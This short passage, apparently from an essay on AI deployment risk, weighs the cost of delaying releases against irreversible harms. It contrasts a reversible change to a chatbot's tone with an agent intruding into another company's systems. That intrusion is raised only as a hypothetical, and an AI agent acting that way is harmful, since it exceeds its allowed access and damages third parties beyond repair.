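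Delay can also harm people by keeping a useful model from those who need it, and most faults in a chatbot are minor and reversible. OpenAI could restore the earlier GPT-4o, but it could not undo an intrusion into another company's systems. A developer therefore has more reason to accept false alarms and delay before giving an agent network access than before changing a chatbot's tone.
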